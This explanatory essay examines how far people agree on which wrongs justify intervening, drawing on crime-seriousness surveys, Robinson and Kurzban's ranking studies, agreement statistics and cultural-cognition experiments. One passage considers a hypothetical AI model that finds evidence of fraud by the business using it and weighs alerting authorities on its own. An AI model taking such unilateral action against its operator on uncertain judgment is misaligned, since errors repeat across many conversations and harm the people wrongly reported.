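# How Much People Agree on Which Wrongs Justify Intervening Against Someone

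## What it means to agree that a wrong justifies intervention

Most people think that some wrongs justify stepping in against the person who commits them and that others are better left alone. Someone who sees a man kicking a stranger on the ground may shout at him or call the police, but will probably let a queue-jumper pass. People differ on a wide range of cases between these, where wrongly intervening and wrongly holding back both do harm. A call to the police can save a victim, but it can also bring officers to the door of someone who did nothing.

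Criminal lawyers and philosophers have mostly approached the question by asking how much punishment a wrong deserves, and psychologists by asking which bystanders act. Technology companies now have to decide in practice when to intervene. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), for example, the company notifies the police when a user's conversations with ChatGPT indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

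A *severity judgment* is a person's view of how serious a wrong is. It can be a rank (theft is worse than littering), a rating (theft scores 60 out of 100) or an amount of punishment (theft deserves six months in prison). An *intervention* is an act against someone to stop, report or punish a wrong. In *Personality processes of everyday moral courage*, Baumert, Mentrup and colleagues (2023) count confronting the wrongdoer, taking the victim out of reach, and calling in an authority or other bystanders as interventions. They write about third parties, who are neither wrongdoer nor victim, but victims, employers and police officers intervene too. A *threshold* is the level of severity and certainty above which a person thinks an intervention is justified, or an automated system triggers one.

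People can think an intervention is justified without carrying it out. A witness may be sure that somebody ought to call the police but keep quiet out of fear. Her threshold for intervention depends on what she thinks is right, even if she doesn't act on it.

### From a wrong to an action

Suppose a woman hears a crash and a man's raised voice through the wall of her flat, and wonders whether her neighbour is beating his partner. She has to work out several things before she decides to call the police.

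She needs some idea of how beating a partner compares with other wrongs. Presumably she thinks it is worse than playing loud music at midnight but not as bad as murder. This is ranking, which means judging only which of two wrongs is worse.

She also has to decide whether she is hearing a beating. The noise could come from a film, or from a shelf falling and a man swearing. Two neighbours with identical views on domestic violence can still disagree about whether they are hearing violence or an accident. Robinson (2013), in *Disagreements about Justice*, distinguishes this kind of dispute from disputes about blame. People who read an ambiguous account of a crime may disagree about the facts without disagreeing about how blameworthy the offender is relative to others.

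Absolute severity is how bad a wrong is by itself, or how much of a response it deserves. A person can know that a beating is worse than loud music without knowing whether it is bad enough to justify calling the police, since many things are worse than loud music.

How certain someone must be before intervening is a separate question from whether they recognise the wrong, though the two are easily confused. Suppose two neighbours hear the same noise and both put the chance of a beating at 60 percent. One calls at once because 60 percent is enough when someone may be getting hurt. The other waits to hear more because a false accusation would also be a serious wrong.

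Last, somebody has to act in some particular way. The woman could knock on the door herself, ring the landlord, speak to the man's family or call the emergency number. Jones, Robinson and Kurzban (2007), in *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice*, point out that two cultures could condemn the same act, and even rank it equally high among wrongs, while disagreeing about whether the state, the family or someone else should punish it.

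Baumert and colleagues describe a family of psychological models that divide intervention into similar steps, adapting Bibb Latané and John Darley's work on why people help. A witness notices and interprets a violation, takes responsibility, chooses an effective means, and weighs the downsides and risks. The models aim to predict who will act, so they give a lot of weight to danger to the witness. They don't include ranking wrongs against each other, presumably because a witness usually faces one wrong at a time. Ranking still belongs on the list, because the best-known case for broad moral agreement rests on it. *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, by Robinson and Kurzban, reports that intuitions about physical aggression, taking without consent and deception in transactions are widely shared across demographics and cultures. How much that agreement matters for intervention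 depends on whether it carries over to the other steps.

### Agreement on order, on amount and on where to draw the line

*Ranking agreement* is agreement on which of two wrongs is worse. *Absolute agreement* is agreement on how bad a single wrong is, or how strong a response it deserves. People agree on a threshold when they agree on which of the cases they are considering justify intervening.

Theorists of punishment have argued for decades over the difference between ranking penalties correctly and setting the right severity. They call a scale of penalties ordinally proportionate if worse crimes get harsher penalties, and cardinally proportionate if each penalty fits its crime in absolute terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality* shows why ranking alone is not enough. A legal system could punish every crime, from littering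 up to murder, with fines running from $1 to $100. Another could punish the same crimes with prison terms running from 40 to 60 years. Both systems punish worse crimes more harshly, but the first is absurdly lenient on murder and the second is absurdly harsh on littering.

Sceptics about "deserved" punishment have pointed to this gap. Jones and colleagues quote one of them, John Monahan, who allowed in 1982 that there may be some agreement on relative levels of harm but saw great variation in how people perceive its absolute magnitude. They reply that the sceptics confuse two decisions. A society first picks the harshest punishment it will allow, such as death, life imprisonment or fifteen years. Courts then need only rank offenders. Because many distinguishable cases must fit within a limited range of punishment, each gets a particular place on the scale. If the society changes the maximum,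 every sentence below it moves as well. Robinson (2013), in *Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal*, accepts that people agree on the relative blameworthiness of a set of cases but need not agree on the specific sentence for each.

The reply works reasonably well for prison terms, because they come in degrees, but much less well for intervention, because a person either calls the police or does not. Agreeing on how to respond to the worst wrong does not determine how serious a wrong must be to warrant a call. Everyone may agree that murder warrants one, and that murder is worse than burglary and burglary worse than bicycle theft, yet still disagree about whether to call the police over a stolen bicycle.

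Researchers who study scoring have met the same problem. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, distinguishes consensus, where judges give the same scores, from consistency, where each judge steadily applies their own version of the scale. If one examiner always marks two points below another, the two are perfectly consistent but never give the same score, and a student near the pass mark could pass with one and fail with the other.

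### Three people and five wrongs

People can rank wrongs in the same order and still disagree about which ones justify intervention. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo all rank the same five wrongs identically, from worst to least bad. Each then says which of them would justify calling the police, assuming no doubt about the facts. Ada picks only the worst, Ben picks the worst three, and Cleo picks all five.

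| Wrong | Rank given by all three | Ada calls? | Ben calls? | Cleo calls? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating a stranger unconscious | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unanimous |
| Robbing someone at knifepoint | 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Split |
| Burgling an empty house | 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Split |
| Stealing a bicycle | 4 | No | No | Yes | Split |
| Shoplifting a sandwich | 5 | No | No | Yes | Split |

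Ada and Cleo would rank the five wrongs in the same order, but they disagree about whether intervention is justified for four of them.

The usual measure of how far several rankings agree is Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For *m* people ranking *n* items without ties, the formula, which the science-video publisher JoVE gives with different letters, is

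W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Each item's total is the sum of the ranks people gave it, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total. The more people agree, the further apart the totals are, because some items collect mostly low ranks and others mostly high ones. The denominator of the fraction scales the result so that perfect agreement equals 1.

In the example, *m* is 3 and *n* is 5. The rank totals are 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, and their average is 9. The distances from that average are −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6, so S = 36 + 9 + 0 + 9 + 36 = 90. The top of the fraction is 12 × 90 = 1,080, and the bottom is 9 × (125 − 5) = 1,080, so W = 1. If Cleo alone swapped the bicycle and the sandwich, S would drop to 86 and W to about 0.96.

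This calculation doesn't use the decisions about the police. Ada could decide never to call, or to call about everything, and W would stay at 1. A high W is therefore good evidence that people rank wrongs in the same order, but no evidence that they agree on which ones justify intervening.

Ratings carry more information than ranks. The usual measure of their spread is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared difference between each person's rating and the group's average. It is zero when everyone gives the same rating and grows as the ratings differ more.

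Suppose Ben rates the five wrongs 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40 out of 100. Ada rates each one 20 points lower than Ben does, and Cleo rates each one 20 points higher. All three call the police at a rating of 60 or above. These numbers reproduce the table exactly. The standard deviation is about 16 points for every wrong, and it exposes a disagreement about absolute severity that W missed. (Researchers who treat their participants as a sample divide by one less than the number of people, which would make it 20.)

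The same table can also arise if all three give Ben's ratings, so that the standard deviation is zero throughout, but Ada calls at 80, Ben at 60 and Cleo at 40. They then agree on the order of the wrongs and on how bad each one is, but still split on the same four. Absolute agreement on the ratings therefore does not guarantee agreement on a threshold either.

Whether the ratings might need correcting depends on which version is true. In the first, the gap might come only from how people use the numbers. A correction of the kind Stemler describes, adding 20 points to the severe marker's scores, would then rightly make Ada's 40 equal to Ben's 60. But if Ada thinks burglary is less bad than Ben does, the same correction would erase a moral difference. In the second version, the ratings need no correction, because the three see the wrongs alike and disagree only about what should be done. The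 first version also shows why a common number is a poor test of a common threshold, since all three name 60 but act differently.

### Why acting for many people takes more than a shared ranking

A shared ranking of wrongs limits which combinations people will report. With five wrongs, there are 32 possible combinations, counting the one where a person reports nothing. Someone who never reports a lesser wrong while letting a worse one pass has only six options: none, the worst, the worst two, and so on up to all five. So Ada and Ben will never disagree in such a way that one would report only the bicycle thief and the other only the robber. But the six options still range from never calling the police to always calling them.

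When people share a threshold, that range disappears, even if they disagree about the order. If Ada, Ben and Cleo all draw the line after burglary but disagree about which of the three wrongs above it is worst and which of the two below it is worse, their rank totals could be 6, 6, 6, 13 and 14, which would lower W to 0.76. They would still make the same decision every time, so they agree more about what to do than the group with a perfect W.

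Private individuals can have different thresholds, but the most willing witness then determines which wrongs get reported. If Ada, Ben and Cleo live on one street and see the same things, the police will hear about all five wrongs, because Cleo reports all five. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that in some situations where several well-meaning agents can each take an initiative that affects the others, and each acts on her own judgment, the initiative happens more often than is optimal. They propose a principle that would discourage acting alone. Whether Cleo's calls are an example of this problem depends on the wrong. Most people would probably be glad that one willing witness is enough to get a beating reported, but perhaps not a stolen sandwich.

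An agent that acts on behalf of many people, such as a police force, a company or an AI system, has to apply the same line to everyone's cases. If it adopts Ben's line and encounters a thousand instances of each wrong, it will make 2,000 reports that Ada thinks are unjustified and leave unreported 2,000 wrongs that Cleo thinks it should report, even though all three agree perfectly about the order of the wrongs.

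Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices" because many people with different intentions send it similar messages. It suggests imagining a thousand different users sending the same message. It also considers a case in which Claude, while working on a task, finds evidence that the business using it is running a massive fraud. Before alerting the authorities, Claude would have to judge separately whether the evidence is conclusive, whether another response would be better, whether the good it could do is worth the risk of a mistake, and whether the case really lies outside its normal operation. Being certain that fraud is worse than shoplifting would not help with any of these judgments, because none of them compares one wrong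 with another. Anthropic adds that errors can compound or repeat across conversations, so a poorly chosen threshold for intervening can cause harm many times.

When people share no threshold, such an agent needs a procedure that sets one without requiring everyone to agree. One option is a vote. In the example, the police would hear about the beating, the robbery and the burglary if two of the three people had to favour a call, but only about the beating if all three did. Another option is for an authority to fix a few points and use the shared ranking to place the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this arrangement for punishment, where a jurisdiction picks certain anchor penalties within an acceptable range and places other crimes between them by their relative gravity. The resulting scale applies only in that jurisdiction, and a neighbouring one that ranks crimes the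 same way could properly choose different anchors. Ada and Cleo could both live under a threshold set this way, even if Ada thought it too low and Cleo thought it too high.

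## How people rank wrongs by seriousness

Ada, Ben and Cleo are invented, as is their perfect agreement on the order of the five wrongs. Since the 1960s, criminologists have measured how closely real people agree, mostly by asking them how serious each crime on a list is.

### Scoring crimes

Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang established the method that later studies followed in *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964). They wanted a crime index that gave a stabbing more weight than a petty theft, and they based the weights on people's judgments of severity. They wrote 141 detailed descriptions of offences. In one, the offender stabs someone with a knife, and the victim sees a physician but needs no further treatment. The judges, police officers and students who scored the offences agreed closely, and later researchers found similar scores in other countries. In 1974, Peter Rossi and colleagues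 used the method with ordinary households, asking 200 adults in Baltimore to rate 140 crimes. Black and white residents gave similar average ratings, and so did men and women.

The US National Survey of Crime Severity of 1977 was far larger. The Department of Justice asked 60,000 people about 204 crimes, with each person rating 25 of them, according to the Mises Institute, an American free-market think tank. Trespassing in a private backyard scored 0.6, a shove that needed no medical treatment 1.5, and breaking into a building to steal $10 worth of property 3.2. Snatching a handbag with $10 in it scored 4.9, and a beating that sent the victim to a doctor 6.2. Both thefts took $10, so the handbag snatching presumably scored higher because it involved confronting the owner. The scores give proportions as well as a ranking, with the beating about four times as serious as the shove and ten times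 as serious as the trespass.

Stylianou's 2003 review of the field describes many surveys, which generally found that groups differing in gender, race, education, income or country produce similar scales of seriousness. Groups do differ on particular offences, such as tax evasion or, between men and women, rape.

Researchers are less sure what people are judging when they rate seriousness. They have usually divided it into harm, meaning how much damage an act does, and wrongfulness, meaning how bad it is to do such a thing. *Measuring the public's perceptions of crime seriousness* (2025), a review in the Journal of Criminology that also develops a new scale, argues that this research has often failed to combine harm and wrongfulness systematically with intent, or to consider the wider category that an offence belongs to. Intent could affect how people rank offences. A careless driver who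 kills a pedestrian does more harm than a gunman who shoots at someone and misses, but the gunman's intent is much worse. Two people who give intent different weights could rank the two offenders in opposite orders and still agree about nearly everything else on the list.

### What averages hide

Most of these results compare averages, such as men's and women's average ratings of a crime. Averages can match closely even when individuals disagree. Each person's rating partly reflects views they share with everyone else and partly reflects their own. Someone whose car was stolen last month may rate car theft unusually high, and someone who sympathizes with shoplifters may rate shoplifting unusually low. Averaging fifty people's ratings cancels out most of these individual differences.

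The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result in the theory of testing, gives the size of this effect. It uses the correlation between two people's ratings, which is 1 if the ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. If two people's ratings correlate at *r* on average, the reliability of the mean of *k* people's ratings is

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Reliability here means the expected correlation between the average ratings of two separate groups of *k* people. If two people's ratings correlate at only 0.4, the formula gives 50(0.4) / (1 + 49(0.4)) = 20 / 20.6 = 0.97 for groups of 50. A researcher who compared 50 men with 50 women could then report almost perfect agreement between the sexes, even though one person's ratings would be a poor guide to another's.

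Larger samples make the averages look even more reliable. In the National Survey of Crime Severity, 60,000 people rated 25 crimes each, or more than 7,000 ratings per crime. With that many raters, the formula gives 0.999 even if two people's ratings correlate at only 0.1. Stable averages in a survey of this size are therefore almost no evidence that individuals agree. Sellin and Wolfgang themselves warned in 1985 that strong agreement among subgroups might hide differences between individuals.

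Few researchers have directly measured how much individuals' ratings of seriousness differ. Rossi and colleagues did so in 1991 by correlating each person's ratings with the average ratings of the whole sample, and found a mean correlation of 0.54. If the average captures everything that people have in common, two people who each correlate with it at 0.54 will correlate with each other at about 0.54 × 0.54, or 0.29. Yet the averages of two groups of 50 such people would correlate at about 0.95. The same ratings could therefore support a claim of consensus or of disagreement, depending on whether the researcher compared groups or individuals.

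Researchers tried to explain individual differences using surveys of more than 8,000 residents of the German cities of Mannheim, Heidelberg and Pforzheim, conducted between 2016 and 2019. Residents rated up to 14 offences from 1 (not bad at all) to 7 (very bad). The researchers placed both people and offences on a map, where the distance between a person and an offence represented how bad that person thought the offence was. A single two-dimensional map fitted the ratings well, but people stood in different places on it. Older people, and people who placed more value on security and tradition, had more similar distances to the various offences, which means they distinguished less between petty offences and worse ones. Gender had no systematic effect.

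Sharing a map of offences is a weaker kind of agreement than sharing a ranking. Two residents of Mannheim could share the map and still disagree about which of two offences is worse, just as two people can agree on the layout of a town when one lives nearer the church and the other nearer the station.

Measured agreement also depends on which offences a survey includes. The German questionnaire left out murder, rape and arson because the researchers expected people's ratings of them to vary too little. That makes sense for a study of individual differences, but it probably makes the public look more divided than a full list of crimes would.

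### Ranking twenty-four offenders

In 2007, Robinson and Kurzban chose cases on which they expected people to agree, and asked participants to rank the cases instead of rating them.

According to *Realism, Punishment, and Reform* (Robinson, Jones and Kurzban, 2010), Robinson and Kurzban started from general principles that they thought nearly everyone accepts. Harming a person is worse than damaging property, and a bigger injury is worse than a smaller one. Causing harm on purpose is worse than causing it recklessly, which is worse than causing it negligently. An intrusion is worse the more privacy the victim could expect. They then wrote cases that could be ranked using only principles like these. As an example of deception, they used a shop clerk who shortchanges a customer, because almost everybody has the same expectations of a simple purchase. The scenarios therefore leave out facts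 that people dispute. The law professors Donald Braman, Dan Kahan and David Hoffman, whose criticism the article answers, stress that there are significant controversies about violence, theft and deception.

Participants put 24 cards, each describing a short scenario, in order of how much punishment the offender deserved. *Criminal Law's Core Principles* (Robinson, 2021) lists the offences, which included theft, fraud, assault, burglary, robbery, kidnapping, rape, several kinds of homicide, and torture. Some of the offenders had acted in self-defence, under duress or by mistake, and some were mentally ill. Offences of these kinds make up 94.9 percent of those committed in the United States. The participants were less representative than the offences, since 64 percent were women, 91 percent were white, and 94 percent had at least a four-year degree.

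Kendall's W for participants' rankings of the 24 cards was 0.95. Participants agreed on 96 percent of pairwise judgments, so a typical participant departed from the common order on about 11 of the 276 possible pairs. An online follow-up also found very high agreement, even though people tend to give noisier answers when they do such a task on their own computers.

Averaging can't explain this result, because W depends on how closely individual rankings match. With more than a handful of people, W is close to the average correlation between two people's rankings, so that correlation was typically about 0.95 among Robinson and Kurzban's participants. In Rossi's 1991 sample, the correlation between two people was probably about 0.3. The selection of cases must account for part of this gap. The cards may account for more of it, because they let people compare cases side by side, and ranking removes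 differences in how people use a scale.

To show how unusual 0.95 is, Jones and colleagues compare it with results from other ranking tasks. People who judge the brightness of groups of spots reach about the same figure. Readers of a travel magazine who ranked eight destinations by attractiveness reached 0.52, and economists who ranked the top twenty journals in their field reached only 0.095. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how unusual the moral agreement is, because a high W is easier to get when the items differ widely. The cards ran from an innocent mistake to torture and murder, while the economists had to separate journals that were all near the top of their field.

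When wrongs range widely in seriousness, W can be surprisingly high even if people agree only roughly on their order. If a large group of people all sorted the 24 cards into the same four piles of six, from trivial to dreadful, and then ordered the cards within each pile at random, W would still be about 0.94, because moving a card a few places barely changes it. But they would agree on only about 89 percent of pairwise judgments. Robinson and Kurzban's 96 percent therefore means that their participants agreed on finer distinctions than four piles. This pairwise figure is more informative than W about whether people can tell neighbouring wrongs apart.

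Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig (2010), in *The Disutility of Injustice*, gave 12 of the 24 scenarios to 317 people from across the United States, whose education varied much more than the first sample's. W fell to 0.86, which is still high, and the average order did not change.

The 317 participants then added 12 summaries of real cases to the same ranking. American courts had punished the offenders in these cases under rules meant to control crime, such as "three strikes" laws, which impose long sentences on repeat offenders, and the felony murder rule, which makes everyone involved in a felony liable for murder if someone dies during it. Participants agreed only moderately on the order of these cases (W = 0.52). Finally, they chose a sentence for each of the 24 offenders. The table gives some of the results.

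| Case | Average rank (24 = worst) | Average sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting someone from ambush | 23.3 | Between life and death |
| Owning pit bulls that accidentally maul someone to death | 19.0 | 20.6 years |
| Drowning one's children to save them from hell | 18.4 | 26.3 years |
| Attempting to rob a petrol station | 16.0 | 9.1 years |
| Killing a police officer believed to be an alien | 15.6 | 16.5 years |
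| Slapping and bruising someone at a record store | 11.8 | 3.9 years |
| Stealing a microwave from a house | 10.1 | 2.3 years |
| Stealing a clock radio from a car | 8.7 | 1.9 years |
| Taking whole pies from a buffet | 6.2 | 8.3 months |
| Taking someone's umbrella by mistake | 2.2 | 1.8 months |

The woman who drowned her children has a lower average rank than the dogs' owner but a longer average sentence, even though the computer program let participants give her the longer sentence only if they had ranked her as worse.

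The two averages can place her differently only if participants disagreed about where she belonged. Some must have ranked her above the dogs' owner, probably with a very long sentence, while others ranked her well below. The most likely reason is her mental illness. The officer's killer, who was also mentally ill, ranks below the attempted robber but has a sentence seven years longer. Few participants may therefore have chosen a rank near the average of 18.4.

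The average sentence of nearly two months in jail for taking an umbrella by mistake is also misleading. This isn't a crime, so most participants probably imposed no sentence and a few imposed long ones.

### Where the agreement gives out

After finding such strong agreement, Robinson and Kurzban looked for its limits in a second study, using 12 scenarios on contested subjects. In his 2010 review of the work for the legal journal Jotwell, Orin Kerr mentions drunk driving, drug offences, late-term abortion and prostitution. Other scenarios involved date rape and bestiality. Participants disagreed about how these wrongs ranked against each other and against traditional offences.

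Participants also disagreed about whether some of the acts should be crimes at all. 21.9 percent assigned no criminal liability for using marijuana, 23.4 percent for prostitution and 42.2 percent for bestiality, although all three scenarios described crimes under the law at the time. These percentages matter more for intervention than the rankings do, because someone who thinks prostitution should be legal will probably see no reason to call the police about it.

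Robinson and colleagues describe a continuum of agreement about the relative blameworthiness of wrongs. Nearly everyone ranks a small set of wrongs alike, which they call the core, and disagreement grows as other offences and facts are added. Robinson and Kurzban found that the core includes ordinary cases of physical aggression, taking without consent and deception in exchanges.

Robinson and colleagues define core wrongs as those that people agree about across demographic groups, so agreement about core wrongs is true by definition. Robinson and Kurzban discovered that such wrongs exist and that they include common kinds of violence and theft. Finding out whether another wrong, such as secretly reading a partner's messages, is also in the core would require a study. An offence can also have some cases in the core and others outside it. Robinson and colleagues say explicitly that people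 can disagree about some cases of theft.

They do think the boundary is real. They challenge their critics to produce as much agreement on the second study's contested scenarios as the first study found, and they doubt anyone can. The later W of 0.52 for the crime-control cases is consistent with this. Several of those cases involved drugs, underage sex or mental illness, and the same people agreed much less when ranking them than when ranking the 12 original scenarios.

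Robinson and colleagues claim agreement in the first study only on relative blameworthiness, not on amounts of punishment. Robinson and Kurzban designed one scenario as a borderline case, in which someone takes food away from an all-you-can-eat buffet against the rules. Participants almost all agreed on where it ranked, but disagreed about whether it deserved any criminal liability.

The buffet case is direct evidence that people can agree on how a wrong ranks against others without agreeing on whether it is serious enough to justify a response. Participants read the same facts and ranked the scenario in roughly the same place, but they split on a yes-or-no question about criminal punishment. Ada and Cleo disagree about the stolen bicycle in the same way. Criminal punishment is more drastic than most interventions, and people might agree more easily that a waiter should say something. That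 would need separate evidence, because the shared ranking gives no reason to expect it.

People also differ in how harsh they are overall, and Robinson points out in *Disagreements about Justice* that this obscures how much they agree on which wrongs are more blameworthy than others. Harshness is harder to set aside when deciding whether to intervene, because it affects how serious a person thinks a wrong must be to justify intervening.

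### Why there is a core at all

Robinson and Kurzban's participants had not agreed on a ranking beforehand, and most had probably never compared a shortchanging clerk with a burglar. Jones and colleagues discuss two ways the participants could have come to rank the cases so similarly.

Jones and colleagues prefer the explanation that evolution has given people a specialised learning system, a readiness to acquire certain intuitions about wrongdoing, much as many linguists think children are prepared to learn a language. They don't mean that the intuitions are hard-wired, since genes always work together with an environment. Robinson suggests in *Criminal Law's Core Principles* that this readiness was an advantage because groups could not sustain the cooperation they depended on unless their members accepted the core principles.

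The alternative is general social learning. People may learn that a beating is worse than a theft the way they learn table manners or the value of money, from parents, neighbours and their own mistakes. Groups could then have developed similar rules over many generations because those rules helped them function.

Jones and colleagues argue that social learning should have produced much more variety, given how differently people and groups live. But groups share some problems. Wherever people live together, somebody will be tempted to hit a rival or take a neighbour's food, and a group that tolerates this won't last long. Similar problems could lead to similar rules without any specialised system. *Defending a Social Learning Explanation*, a reply to Jones and colleagues, argues that the theory of accumulated social learning predicts a widely shared core just as the evolutionary theory does.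 If so, the existence of the core doesn't favour either theory.

Jones and colleagues also argue that people don't learn these judgments. People find it obvious that one offender is worse than another but often can't explain why, and it is hard to teach a lesson that one can't put into words. This is weak evidence, since most people learned to ride a bicycle but few could explain how they keep their balance.

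Children provide better evidence. According to Robinson, ideas about injury, theft and fairness are among the first principles of justice that young children understand, and moral intuitions appear in a fairly predictable order. Jones and colleagues think these intuitions appear too early for children to have learned anything so complex from other people. But parents also start teaching early. Most toddlers will have been told many times not to hit or snatch, while few will have heard about wrongs such as insider trading. To test whether teaching explains the ranking, researchers would need to study children who were taught very different things about these wrongs and see whether they still rank them the same way.

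Robinson also cites as evidence groups that end up beyond the reach of law, which he says regularly adopt common principles. This evidence is limited because adults in such groups usually grew up with laws and parents, and bring what they learned with them.

The contested cases appear to favour social learning. *Defending a Social Learning Explanation* argues that social learning better explains differences on peripheral issues and is the simpler theory overall. Different upbringings would lead to different views of prostitution or marijuana. Someone who believes in a specialised system can reply that the system covers only the core wrongs and that people learn the rest in the ordinary way. This account fits Robinson and Kurzban's two studies equally well, but it needs two mechanisms instead of one.

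In 2007, Jones and colleagues judged the evolutionary explanation more plausible on the evidence they had. In 2010, the same three researchers wrote in *Realism, Punishment, and Reform* that there were reasons to prefer it but not enough evidence to settle the matter. They added that their advice for lawmakers is the same either way, because core intuitions are hard to change wherever they come from. They believe this mainly because people agree on the core despite differences in income, education, race, religion and politics. If such powerful influences don't change an intuition, they argue, a reformer is unlikely to change it much either.

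This argument is weaker than it looks because rich and poor Americans, though they lead different lives, live under similar criminal laws and watch many of the same films. Their agreement shows that income doesn't affect how people rank wrongs, but it doesn't show whether the things they have in common do.

A more persuasive example is the view that murder deserves more punishment than attempted murder. Most people hold it even if the victim survived only because he bent down to tie his shoe at the right moment. Law professors argue against this view every year but, according to Robinson and colleagues, persuade only a minority of their students. Judgments outside the core seem easier to change. Robinson and colleagues cite anti-smoking campaigns and the American group Mothers Against Drunk Driving as successful attempts to change what people condemn. If they are right, a 1970s ranking of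 robbery and assault should still be a fair guide to what people think today, but one that includes drunk driving or marijuana would need rechecking.

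## Why people who condemn the same wrong disagree about a case

Robinson and Kurzban told their participants what each offender had done, for example that a clerk had shortchanged a customer or that a thief had taken a clock radio from a car. The participants didn't have to work out whether these were cases of cheating and theft. Witnesses, jurors and friends often do. Two people can agree that rape is one of the worst wrongs, hear the same account of an evening, and disagree about whether it describes a rape.

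In *Some Realism about Punishment Naturalism (with Responses)*, Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2010) criticise the idea that people broadly share detailed intuitions about most crimes, which they call Punishment Naturalism. Their follow-up, *A Core of Agreement* (Braman, Kahan and Hoffman, 2010), gives examples of disputes among Americans. Hardly any of the people in these disputes defend murder, rape or theft, but they disagree intensely over whether it is murder when a battered woman kills her husband in his sleep, or when a man kills an attacker he could easily have fled. They also disagree over whether it is rape when a male student persists in intercourse with a woman who repeatedly objects, and whether friends may share digital copies of songs.

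If the objection is right, people who rank wrongs the same way can still disagree about a case before they consider how serious a wrong must be to justify intervening.

### How values could affect what people see

People who condemn the same wrong sometimes disagree about a case because they know different things. Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009) argue in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* that people's values also affect which facts they perceive, and draw on three psychological theories to explain how.

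According to Mark Alicke's work on blame, people generally blame someone only if they think he chose to act and that his action caused harm. But they more readily see choice, causation and harm when they disapprove of the person's conduct or way of life, even if their disapproval has nothing to do with the harm. A person who despises drug use might say that a driver with drugs in his car caused a collision, but attribute the same collision to the wet road if the driver had been on his way home from church.

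According to the theory of identity-protective cognition, people process information selectively to protect beliefs common in their groups, because they stand to lose by breaking with friends over such a belief. According to the theory of cultural cognition, people tend to think that behaviour they admire is safe and that behaviour they look down on is dangerous. Someone who admires business may doubt that industry harms the environment, while someone who blames business for inequality may readily believe it.

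Kahan and colleagues measure values on two scales. One runs from hierarchical people, who think rank, gender and class should help determine people's duties and opportunities, to egalitarians, who reject this. The other runs from individualists, who expect people to look after themselves, to communitarians, who think society should meet everyone's basic needs. If the theories are right, people who condemn the same wrongs should disagree about particular cases in a predictable pattern, with those who share values tending to see the same facts.

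### The police chase

One night in 2001, police in Georgia tried to stop Victor Harris for driving at 73 miles per hour in a 55 zone, but he fled. After a chase of about seven minutes, Officer Timothy Scott deliberately rammed Harris's car, and the crash paralysed Harris from the neck down. Harris sued, but in 2007 eight of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled for Scott without letting a jury hear the case. They thought video from the police cars showed the danger of Harris's driving so clearly that no reasonable jury could believe his account, and the Court put the video on its website. Justice Stevens, the only dissenter, thought the same video supported Harris.

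Kahan and colleagues showed about six minutes of the footage to roughly 1,350 American adults. They told participants the undisputed facts, including the ramming and the injury, and asked them to respond as jurors. About three quarters agreed that the danger Harris posed justified ending the chase in a way that put his life at risk, and 74 percent held him more at fault than the police. Participants were more divided over the chase itself, which 45 percent thought wasn't worth the danger to the public.

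The minority who sided with Harris tended to be similar in race, politics and attitudes toward hierarchy. Participants rated their agreement that the force was justified from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). White participants averaged 4.55 and Black participants 3.51. Conservatives averaged 4.80 and liberals 4.01. The more hierarchical half of the sample averaged 4.73 and the more egalitarian half 4.14.

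Because these characteristics often go together, the researchers also used a statistical model to predict the answers of four imaginary jurors. Ron is a wealthy, white, conservative Republican from Arizona with strongly hierarchical and individualist values. Linda is a Black liberal Democrat from Pennsylvania on a modest salary, and Bernie is a white left-wing professor from Vermont. Linda and Bernie both have strongly egalitarian values. Pat is average in every respect. The table shows the predicted percentage of people like each juror who would agree at least slightly with each statement.

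| Statement | Ron | Pat | Bernie | Linda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris put the public at great risk of death | 93 | 88 | 75 | 67 |
| The chase wasn't worth the danger to the public | 24 | 44 | 73 | 77 |
| Harris was more at fault than the police | 94 | 79 | 47 | 29 |
| The danger justified ramming the car | 87 | 78 | 42 | 36 |

The jurors differ least on how dangerous Harris's driving was, which is the question closest to what the cameras recorded. Ron and Linda differ by 26 points on that question and by 65 on who was more at fault. With other characteristics controlled for, hierarchical values had no significant effect on how much danger to the public people saw, but they affected every other answer. Who was at fault and whether a chase is worth the danger are partly moral questions, so two viewers could see the same swerving car and disagree about whether the police should have let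 it go. The experiment is therefore better evidence that values affect what people conclude from a video than that values affect what they see in it.

Ron and Linda are also unusual because each has characteristics that all push in the same direction. Across the whole sample, the characteristics in the model explained only about 4 to 14 percent of the variation in answers, depending on the question. Most of the disagreement was among people for whom the model predicted the same answers.

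Experience might also explain some of the pattern. Black Americans are more likely to have had bad encounters with the police, or to know someone who has, and people can learn from such encounters without protecting an identity. But older participants saw about as much danger in Harris's driving as younger ones did. Justice Stevens had suggested that older people would see less because they learned to overtake on dark two-lane roads.

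### Consent and protest

In an experiment reported in *Culture, Cognition, and Consent*, Kahan (2010) gave 1,500 American adults the key facts of *Commonwealth v. Berkowitz*, a Pennsylvania acquaintance rape case involving two college students. Nobody disputed that the woman had repeatedly said "no" immediately before and during intercourse. Participants judged whether she had consented, whether the man could reasonably have thought she had, and whether a court should convict him.

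People with hierarchical values were more likely to think that the man had reasonably understood the woman to be consenting. Women overall were no more or less likely than men to favour conviction, but hierarchical women, especially older ones, were particularly inclined to side with the man. Kahan attributes this to concern about status. In communities that disapprove of casual sex, some people believe that a woman may say "no" and mean "yes" to protect her reputation. Women who have earned respect by following the traditional rules have the most to lose if others can break those rules without censure, so they have the strongest motive to see the complainant as a rule-breaker. This theory fits the results, but it concerns unconscious motives, which people's answers can't directly confirm.

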